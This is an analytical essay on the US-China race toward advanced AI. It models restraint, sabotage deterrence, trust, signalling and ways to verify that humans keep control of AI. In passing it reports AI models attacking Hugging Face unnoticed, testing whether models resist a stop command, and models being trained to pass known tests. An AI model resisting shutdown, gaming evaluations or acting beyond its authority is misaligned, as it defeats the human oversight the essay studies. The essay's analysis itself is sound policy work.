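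The length of a round depends on how quickly each state notices what the other does. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and each state checks on the other once a year, A is at the threshold for cheating. If they check every month, the chance that AGI arrives between checks is under 6 per cent. But if the chance is 10 per cent per round and B needs five rounds to notice that A has dismissed its approvers, there is a 41 per cent chance that AGI arrives before B punishes A.

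The result also depends on the interim returns. Repetition helps in a long race only if mutual restraint yields more per round than mutual acceleration before AGI arrives. That may be true if a race forces both states to spend heavily without gaining on each other, but faster research might also bring better medicines and software sooner. If mutual acceleration yielded 3.5 per round instead of 2, cheating would be slightly better than restraint even when AGI had only a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round. The acceleration meant to punish cheating would make both states more prosperous while they waited, and the danger at the end would no longer outweigh that benefit.

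### Sabotage as an outcome and as a threat

So far we have assumed that A can respond to B's acceleration only by accelerating too. A could also sabotage B to slow it down, which would let A keep its approvers without falling far behind.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with this option. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

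Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because in Abraham and colleagues' model it can restore cooperation. Root's result probably differs because early advantages accumulate. If a rival will grow stronger when left alone, a state that looks ahead has a reason to attack now as well as a reason to cooperate.

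Root's last version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to other actors. These risks could create conditions for the two states to cooperate on nonproliferation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see sabotage as a way to prevent a race. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a form of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

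The two accounts differ over when a state attacks. In Root's equilibrium, each state sabotages the other whatever the other does, so neither gains safety by holding back. Deterrence requires sabotage to depend on the rival's behavior. A's threat to attack B's laboratory keeps the peace only if B believes that A will attack if B races and will leave B alone otherwise.

In the payoff table, a credible threat of this kind lowers T, the payoff for accelerating alone. With the numbers above, T is 76 and the payoff for mutual restraint is 70, so the expected loss from sabotage must exceed 6 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If sabotage has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, it would have to lower the accelerating state's payoff by more than 24 points, which is 40 per cent of the difference between coming first and coming second, so a setback of a few weeks would not be enough.

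Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts the chance that China sabotages American AI development and the United States backs down at about 25 per cent. The estimate assumes the United States is in the lead and multiplies three probabilities. There is a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI development and delays it by at least six months. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

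The first claim holds only if AI advances at the right speed. China may not notice in time if progress is too sudden, while slow progress may never give the United States a decisive lead and would let China follow. Some influential people in China also doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. China also has much less reason to attack if nuclear weapons would still protect it.

Fear of escalation is the most serious objection to the second claim. China's options range from cyberattacks and having someone cut a data centre's cables to missile strikes and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the continent. China could credibly threaten the milder actions, but they may achieve little. The severe ones would achieve a great deal but invite war with a nuclear power. AI development also has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch,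 so the United States could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it is more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never did so.

The third claim fails if the United States can keep developing AI while under attack, for example by using fortified underground sites or spreading training over many places. The American lead currently comes from a concentration of computing power that China could target. Even an attack that destroyed nothing might work if it left American officials unsure whether someone had tampered with their models.

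According to Delaney, supporters of deterrence by sabotage should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strictest cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see and interrupt the work. But weak security also makes the models easier to steal. A government that feared sabotage would probably hide or harden its laboratories instead. Its rival would then know less about its progress, which, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, makes the race more dangerous unless small leads are decisive.

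A more basic difficulty is that a threat of sabotage could hardly enforce A's rule that humans approve each experiment. Satellites can show how many cooling towers a data centre has, so the threat might enforce a limit on the size of training runs, and therefore a slowdown or a halt. But satellites can't show whether a researcher approves each experiment inside. If B dismissed its approvers and changed nothing else, A would see nothing to respond to. If A attacked on suspicion while B still had its approvers, B would learn that keeping them had not protected it.

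Other researchers at RAND would rather make such threats unnecessary. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want greater resilience but do not try to restrict the pace of AI. A can build resilience without B's consent and without inspecting B's laboratory, but it still needs people who can stop its own systems if those are the danger.

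## What each government believes about the risk and about its rival

In an assurance game, State A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks State B is to restrain itself. How confident A must be in B's restraint before restraining itself depends on how dangerous A thinks acceleration is and how much it thinks oversight slows development.

### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *q*. A's two choices are then worth:

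- restraint: *q*R + (1 − *q*)S
- acceleration: *q*T + (1 − *q*)P

Restraint is better when *q*(R − T) is larger than (1 − *q*)(P − S). The required trust, the lowest value of *q* at which A's restraint pays, is therefore

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what A loses by holding back while B accelerates, and R − T is what A loses by accelerating while B holds back.

In the running example's assurance game, R is 70, T is 62, P is 50 and S is 38. The required trust is 12 / (8 + 12), or 60 per cent. In the RAND model, P − S always equals *g* and R − T equals *c* − *g*, so the formula simplifies to *g*/*c*.

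If A believed that acceleration did twice as much harm, *c* would rise to 40 and the required trust would fall to 30 per cent. If the approvers were slower, so that a restrained A had only a 20 per cent chance of beating an accelerating B, *g* would rise to 18 and the required trust to 90 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes easier as the fear of losing control grows and harder as the speed advantage grows.

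For a disaster with a loss of 200, the tipping point was an added risk of 6 percentage points. We can therefore also express the required trust as 6 divided by the added risk A believes in, measured in percentage points. The table compares this with the case in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

| Chance that acceleration causes a disaster | Required trust if any acceleration brings the full risk | Required trust if only the winner's AI is dangerous |
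|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75% | none is enough (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 10% | 60% | 75% |
| 15% | 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 30% | 0% |

The last column falls faster because A's restraint prevents some disasters even when B accelerates. Under the RAND assumption, a government with only 30 per cent confidence in its rival would hold back only if it believed that acceleration adds at least 20 points of risk. Two governments that agree about the danger can still act differently if one is more suspicious of the other.

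### How doubt spreads

Each government has to estimate its rival's intentions, but those intentions depend on what the rival expects from it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how this feedback can magnify a small doubt until both sides arm.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, which may be political as well as financial, but not its rival's. Nearly all possible states would prefer that neither side armed. A few have such low costs that they would arm whatever the other did.

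If a few states are eager to arm, states that are only slightly less eager will arm too, because their rival might be one of those few. States a little more reluctant then have both kinds of rival to fear, so they also arm. Under some conditions this continues until every state arms, however peaceful, even though each thinks it very unlikely that its rival is truly aggressive. Thomas Schelling described such a spiral in 1960, and Baliga and Sjöström later worked out the conditions under which it leads every state to arm.

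The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose each government keeps its estimate of the added risk to itself, and its rival knows only that the estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 15 points. A government whose estimate is below 6 will accelerate regardless of what its rival does, and each government has a 10 per cent chance of facing such a rival. Neither can therefore be more than 90 per cent confident that the other will hold back. A government with an estimate below 6.7 needs more confidence than that, so it accelerates too, and the chance of facing an accelerating rival rises to 17 per cent.

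As the reasoning continues, the chance rises to 22, 27, 32, 38, 47, 64 and finally 100 per cent. Even a government that puts the risk at 15 points and needs only 40 per cent confidence ends up accelerating.

If the estimates instead range from 5 to 20 points, the spiral stops when the chance reaches about 12 per cent, because fewer governments are close to the margin. Mutual acceleration is still possible, since a government that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, but it is no longer the only equilibrium. Aggressive rivals matter most when many other governments are almost as ready to accelerate, because fear of each group leads the next to accelerate too.

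Baliga and Sjöström also point out that the spiral can't start if everyone knows what one of the two states wants. In the example with estimates from 5 to 15 points, suppose it were common knowledge that A's estimate was 10. A would need 60 per cent confidence in B and could have 90 per cent, so it would keep its approvers. B would know this and keep its own, unless it was the one government in ten that accelerates regardless. A government could therefore do much to encourage restraint by making its own fear of losing control believable, even if it learned nothing about its rival.

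Officials don't really reason through eight such steps. But they may reach the same result by reacting to each other, as participants tended to do in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. If governments behave similarly, a rival's latest move may influence them more than a better estimate of the risk.

### Talk and costly signals

A government that plans to accelerate has as much reason to sound peaceful as one that doesn't, because both want their rivals to hold back. This makes it hard for a government to convince its rival of what it wants just by talking.

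Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found that free, unenforceable talk can prevent an arms race. They divide states into "normal", "fairly tough" and "very tough". Normal states are the most reluctant to arm, and the very tough include the few that always arm. Before deciding whether to arm, each state announces that it is a dove or a hawk.

Normal states say "dove" because that makes the rival least likely to arm. Very tough states also say "dove", since they hope to arm against a rival that doesn't. Fairly tough states say "hawk" because they care most about matching the other side, and this answer removes the uncertainty about what it will do. If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each has learned that the other isn't one of the states that always arm. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm.

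If both states say "dove", a normal state can hold back. The fairly tough states have identified themselves, so fear no longer spreads through them from the states that always arm to the normal ones. Holding back still carries a small risk, because the other state might be lying. When states that always arm are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

This equilibrium requires a high probability that the game is an assurance game, since talk achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. There is also always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the talk.

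History offers examples of each strategy, and they suggest that a government's tone is a poor guide to what it will do. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, hoping to prevent a battleship race, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, in a treaty he didn't intend to respect. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it.

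An action that requires a sacrifice can reveal more than a speech. In Andrew Kydd's 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström summarise it, "greedy" states want war and "security seekers" want peace, and a state's early decisions about arms can signal which kind it is. The signal works only if a greedy state would lose too much by imitating a security seeker.

We can use the running example to calculate how large a sacrifice that requires. Suppose A will restrain itself if B sends a signal that requires a sacrifice, and accelerate if B doesn't. A trustworthy B, which thinks acceleration adds 10 points of risk, gets 70 from mutual restraint and 50 from mutual acceleration, so it would sacrifice up to 20 to send the signal. An untrustworthy B, which thinks acceleration adds 3 points, would send the signal and then accelerate alone. It would get 76 instead of 64, so it would sacrifice up to 12. Only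 a trustworthy government would send a signal that requires a sacrifice of between 12 and 20.

In general, the signal's cost must lie between *g* and the trustworthy government's *c*. If *g* rose to 18, the range would shrink to between 18 and 20. So a larger speed advantage both increases the amount of trust needed and makes it harder to earn. The range can be wider if the signal costs an untrustworthy government more than a trustworthy one, as opening a laboratory to outsiders might.

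### What American leaders say about the danger

President Trump has often talked as though *c* were close to zero. On 14 September 2026 he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. For a leader who fully believed the risk was a hoax, any speed advantage would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

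His other statements and actions don't fit that belief very well. In the same posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. A day earlier, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had reported that he was not against some guardrails. At the end of September he said that he and the heads of AI companies had signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

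In November an interviewer for *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to keep its lead over China. The choice of game depends on nearly the same question. Trump replied that the dangers were manageable and he would work with Democrats on safeguards. He said he didn't mind guardrails, but he didn't want them to leave the country a distant second to China, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

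Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) took this as a sign of openness, and it is milder than "hoax". But Trump was already willing to accept some guardrails in September, so his tone may have changed more than his beliefs. In both months he accepted safeguards as long as they didn't make the country lose its lead.

These statements, like the British railway memorandum of 1903, leave out the case in which neither side goes ahead. Trump has explained why he wouldn't hold back if China pressed on, which puts P above S. He hasn't said what he would do if he were sure China would hold back, so we can't tell whether he puts T above R.

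Other American officials talk mainly about falling behind. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China's. Yet the US government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

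### What Chinese leaders say about the danger

When President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Trump's autumn statements contain no comparable sentence.

It is less clear how much danger Xi sees. The four observations at the centre of the speech don't mention superintelligence. In the one on security, he calls for human control alongside measures against abuse and malicious use. In another, he describes AI as a "new engine of world economic growth" and urges countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". He also said China wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". If he thinks the two go together, he may support oversight without expecting it to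 slow AI development.

The speech's passage on safety also included a call for countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which looks like a complaint about American chip restrictions.

Chinese security scholars have been more specific. *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University counts losing control over AI agents among the risks that China and the United States share, along with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks. Sun's colleague Zhou Bo argues that dialogue matters because uncertainty about AI's harms can itself heighten fears. *China Daily* is a state newspaper, so loss of control is evidently an acceptable subject in official media, but this doesn't establish that China's leaders worry about it.

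In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, Washington would learn little from Xi's conciliatory words, because normal and very tough states both send the dovish message. By the same reasoning, Trump's boasts about winning don't rule out restraint. But in the model, both sides also arm when one sounds like a hawk and the other like a dove, which is roughly how the two presidents sounded in the summer and autumn of 2026. Applying the model this literally would be a mistake, since real leaders also address voters, companies and other countries in their speeches.

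### How each government sees the other

China's reaction to a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrates how little trust there was. Amodei called for slower AI development and said that pacing it globally would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions to slow China's progress. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the proposals a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

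Beijing has a reason for this reading besides suspicion. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is worth 70 to each state because each has an even chance of coming first. That value would fall to 58 for China if chip restrictions cut its chance of coming first under mutual restraint to 30 per cent. An American may see a joint slowdown with chip controls as the safest plan available, while a Chinese official sees it as an agreement to stay behind.

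Each government also accuses the other of unfair methods. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China says the United States wants to monopolise the AI industry. Trump said in September that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. On his account, China gains from American caution and has no reason to match it.

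Some people with ties to the two governments are more hopeful. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. Samm Sacks, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but said it would be enough for Trump and Xi to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

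An acknowledgement like that is easy to make and would bind nobody. It would be useful because of what each leader could then assume about the other. If both privately put the risk above the tipping point but neither knows that the other does, they can accelerate because of unfounded doubts about each other. A leader who publicly calls the danger a hoax makes the other side less confident that he will restrain himself, even if he privately takes the danger seriously.

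### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In public, at least, China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to get there before the United States, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that the story of such a race has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the United States.

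Chinese companies still release many of their best models openly, and ABC News describes China's strategy as the pursuit of wide global adoption. This is some evidence that China does not expect to dominate the world through superintelligence, since a state that did would have good reason to keep its most capable models at home. A secret programme would be hard to see, but secrecy often leaves traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

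There is also some evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that AEI cited this plan as a reason not to stop alone. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's plan isn't a government programme, but private companies also do most of the work on American AI, and few people conclude from this that the United States isn't racing.

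If China has been holding back, the reason matters as much as the restraint itself. Its leaders may fear losing control, in which case they would be good partners for an agreement. They may not believe that superintelligence is near, and would start to race once an American breakthrough convinced them. Or they may want to race but lack the chips. The public evidence fits all three explanations, so an American government that took China's present restraint as proof of trustworthiness would be relying heavily on the first being true.

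The finding is still a problem for the handicap argument. Advocates of speed usually say that America must accelerate because China is already doing so. If China isn't racing, America is choosing between racing alone (T) and mutual restraint (R), and fear of a racing rival no longer decides the choice. An American government that still chose to race would need to believe that a lead was worth the added danger for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may then feel compelled to race too, which would make the advocates' claim about China true.

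### Whose beliefs count

A leader's stakes in the race may differ from the country's, which also changes how much trust the leader needs in the rival. Suppose a leader in the running example counts the full gain of 12 but only part of the harm of 20. A leader who counts four fifths of the harm needs 75 per cent confidence in the rival instead of 60. A leader who counts less than three fifths is in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the country is still in an assurance game.

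The investor Michael Burry accuses Trump of having such an interest. He says Trump opposes slowing AI because the AI boom is all that supports the American economy and the president can't risk a downturn, according to 财联社's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026). Burry is famous for betting on falling markets, so he isn't a neutral judge, but stocks did slip on 14 September on the prospect of a slower build-out. A politician could easily give more weight to an election on a known date than to a loss of control that may never happen. China's leaders also have economic reasons to move fast, since Xi said in his speech that the country's core "smart economy" industries amounted to a trillion yuan or more.

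Companies influence what governments believe, partly because they know more about AI than officials do. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calls the risks overblown, and his company sells the chips that a faster build-out would require. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has asked for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases where groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The armed forces can have a similar interest. The US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

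Interests don't explain everything the companies say, however. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for slower development in September, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump criticized their business sense, asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. But their support for rules that would hurt their own companies is also a reason to think they believe their warnings. The harm to them might be small, though, because rules that bound every company and kept the best chips from China could protect the firms that are already ahead.

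The public would bear much of the harm from a disaster and has less to gain from a national victory than the winning firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites 2025 polling in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The paper treats such figures as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Two polls with different questions can't establish a trend, and Trump's statements suggest that a president can move in the opposite direction from voters. The respondents in 2025 were also asked only about a halt, not whether they would still want one if China carried on, or whether they would accept a slower AI industry in return for human approval of its experiments.

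## How a state could show that it keeps humans in control

State A in the running example will keep its human approvers only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that State B will keep its own. If it is only 40 per cent confident, it will drop human approval even if B was going to keep it.

An inspection of B's laboratory could prevent this, and it wouldn't have to be very good. If the inspectors never accuse a state that is complying and catch 56 per cent of violations, a clean report raises A's confidence that B is complying from 40 to 60 per cent. If A had started at 20 per cent, they would have to catch about 83 per cent of violations to raise its confidence to 60 per cent.

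An honest B gains too, since mutual restraint is worth 70 to it and mutual acceleration only 50. So in an assurance game, a state that complies wants inspectors to find out the truth, but human oversight leaves very little evidence for them to find.

### A setting that can change in minutes

Arms inspectors mostly count objects that take a long time to make. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that it would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Inspectors could have missed a month of cheating and still caught it in time.

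A drone that needs human approval to fire may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, which a technician can change in minutes once the inspectors have left or on the first day of a war. Some designs are easier to judge. For example, a weapon with no radio link plainly has no human supervisor after launch.

The ease of dropping human approval matters most where doing so brings an immediate advantage, as it would in the middle of a drone battle. A peacetime inspection therefore reveals little about what a state's forces would do in wartime. A lead in AI research, however, builds up over months, so if B dismissed its approvers, A would not lose much by finding out a month later.

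Inspectors would also have to tell real approval from a formality. Anthropic's testers were present and in charge, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted. The timing of approvals would help, because a person who approves 2,000 experiments in an eight-hour shift spends about 14 seconds on each. Inspectors could learn more by planting dangerous proposals and counting how many the reviewers refused, but few governments would let a rival do that in their best laboratory.

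### What else inspectors learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) describe the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be sure the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even when both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

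American intelligence used the access of United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain struck some of those forces' sites. Saddam had already got rid of most of his banned weapons, but he obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it.

Some American arguments for talking to China would not reassure a Chinese official who had studied the Iraqi case. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who favours AI talks because they show Washington where China is succeeding and failing. Without them, she asked, how could the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"?

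In the running example, suppose A's confidence in B is 40 per cent, so inspectors must catch at least 56 per cent of violations. B will accept an inspection only if the secrets it reveals would set B back by less than the 20 points B gains from mutual restraint. With a light inspection, B would lose only 3 points, but inspectors would catch just 30 per cent of violations, which is too few for A. A thorough inspection would catch 90 per cent, but B would lose 25 points and so would refuse it. If those are the only methods, both states accelerate. A method that caught 60 per cent and set B back by 10 points would make the agreement possible, so research on better methods can matter as much as goodwill.

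Giving inspectors equal access to both states also creates different risks for each. The leading state has more to lose when inspectors see its research methods, while the trailing state may worry more that they will learn where its computing centres are vulnerable to sabotage.

### Where inspection would be easiest

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the chances of an agreement on a technology depend on whether outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use, and on how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating, but if the technology is widespread, that access exposes far more than the forbidden activity. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold.

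For human oversight, the first question becomes whether an inspector can tell supervised use from unsupervised use. Two military systems, or two civilian ones, can look the same even when only one is supervised.

| Use of AI | What an outsider can tell | How widespread the technology is |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | that it is a weapon, but seldom whether a person approves each attack | mainly in armed forces, often with commercial parts |
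| AI agents | almost nothing, since the same model can run with or without approval | throughout business and government |
| AI-run research | almost nothing from outside the laboratory | in a few laboratories, which guard their methods closely |
| Very large training runs | roughly how much computing power a site has, but not what the run is for | in a few very large sites, which often serve ordinary customers too |

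AI agents are the hardest case on both questions. To check compliance with a rule that people must approve every agent's actions, inspectors would have to enter banks, hospitals and ministries, and they still couldn't be sure what happened after they left. Weapons are less widespread, but an inspector who read a drone's software to check for human approval might also learn how to defeat the drone.

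A limit on very large training runs is the easiest to check because it applies to every run, so an inspector doesn't have to know whether a model is meant for missiles or for tax returns. This is awkward for supporters of A's approval rule, which is much harder to check.

Research is easier to inspect in one respect, because it happens in few places. An inspector with access to five or six laboratories could see most of a country's leading work, whereas no number of inspectors could follow its AI agents.

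### Declarations and conditional promises

The easiest thing a state can do is declare that it keeps humans in control. A declaration shows what a government is willing to say publicly, and perhaps which rules it has given its own officials, but the government can lie. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it, then ran a very large secret programme.

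A government that promises "human control" without defining it can claim, without lying, to have kept the promise whether a person approves each attack or a general approves a campaign and leaves the rest to machines.

A conditional promise is more useful. A could promise to keep its approvers as long as B does, and to reconsider if it learns that B has dropped its own. In an assurance game, A has no motive to break this promise while B complies. The condition also reduces the risk of going first, because A isn't bound if B refuses.

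President Kennedy made a promise of this kind in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. The condition was easy to check because an atmospheric explosion spreads fallout that other countries can detect.

Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for espionage, offered two or three, and the treaty left underground tests out. A promise about human approval is closer to the underground case, because A can't see whether B has met the condition. A would have to trust B's word or act on rumour, and a government that wanted to accelerate could always use a rumour to justify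 it.

### Incident alerts and shared tests

An AI incident hotline would let one government warn another that an AI system has done something dangerous, or reassure it that an apparent attack was an accident. If one state's AI agents broke into another's power grid by mistake, a quick call might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, when they undertook to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation.

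A state could report its own AI accidents. The reports would not reveal whether people had approved the actions that led to the accidents, but they would show that somebody was watching the systems. Because such reports are embarrassing, they would also show more convincingly than a speech that the government takes loss of control seriously.

A state can evade a hotline by staying silent or by reporting only what its rival already knows. It may also fail to report an incident because it hasn't noticed it. OpenAI, for example, took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A hotline also fails if the other side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy therefore want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit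 of talking before they need to (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Shared test methods would let both states measure the same dangers in the same way, for example whether a model will resist a command to stop. The results would reveal which dangers each government looks for and some of what its models can do. But a state could still run a model without supervision after it passes every test. It could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or train a model to do well on the known tests.

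Some tests are dangerous to share. A thorough test of whether a model can attack a power grid, for example, contains a lot of information about how to attack one. Tests of whether a model obeys its operators are safer to share, and they are worth sharing even with a rival that nobody can inspect because, as Danzig argued, a rival's accident can hurt everyone.

### Inspecting computing centres

Only inspection would give A evidence that doesn't depend on B's honesty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine how states that distrust each other and are tempted to cheat might still check compliance with agreements about AI. They are fairly optimistic about what is technically possible, provided governments prepare for it.

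Much of this work concerns the chips that train AI models. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a snapshot of the model it is training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the run to check that the record was accurate. They would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock.

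Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site are doing undeclared work, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. To protect commercial secrets, the checks could run on a machine that both states had examined and that reported only whether the record was accurate. Getting both states to trust that machine may be the hardest part.

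Shavit's method shows how much training took place, and with an addition it might also show that people had approved it. The chips could be designed to run an experiment only with a named researcher's digital signature, and inspectors could compare a sample of the work with the signatures. A would then know that someone at B's laboratory had signed, and how many seconds had passed since the previous signature.

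B could still give the signing key to an AI system, or to a researcher who signs everything. It could also do the work on undeclared chips in another building, which the 300-chip sample would not detect. A training run that needs 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it draws so much power, but a laboratory can test a new training method on far fewer.

Inspecting the large sites could still be useful. Suppose B can hide small experiments but must use a declared site to train any model that would give it a decisive lead. B can then get somewhat ahead by cheating, but not very far. Because the speed advantage is smaller, A doesn't need to trust B as much.

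### Locks on warheads and the Soviet "Dead Hand"

For more than sixty years, nuclear powers have had to show each other who controls their weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. A soldier who seized a weapon could not set it off without the code. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference.

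The speech let the United States reveal its precaution without weakening it, because an enemy who knows that a lock exists still doesn't know the code. The Soviet Union could also adopt the idea without admitting inspectors. It later had its own locks, although its leaders had strong reasons to keep their generals from acting alone whatever the Americans did.

But a lock doesn't prove that anyone uses it properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the US Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The US Air Force denies it. Outsiders could still argue about this decades later, which suggests that knowing a lock exists tells them little about the people who hold the code.

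The Soviet Union took the opposite approach with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a strike that killed its leaders. Perimeter became operational in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff failed, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

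Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). So the Soviet Union appears to have kept humans in control of its most automated nuclear system, but it kept both the system and their role in it secret. Western writers learned of the system only in the 1990s, and many still describe it as fully automatic. Its designers had some reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knew about the sensors and command rockets could plan to destroy them first. The Soviet Union faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and chose to give no reassurance.

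Perimeter may also show that automation doesn't always push people aside. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths did not have to fire on an uncertain warning.

### Whether the 2024 statement restrained anyone

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the best-known joint statement on AI and human control, but it probably changed very little.

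The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. Britain and France had made similar ones, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China's leaders have long kept nuclear weapons under tight central control, and there is no public evidence that they planned to let a machine decide whether to use them. The United States and China did not have to dismantle anything and did not accept inspections.

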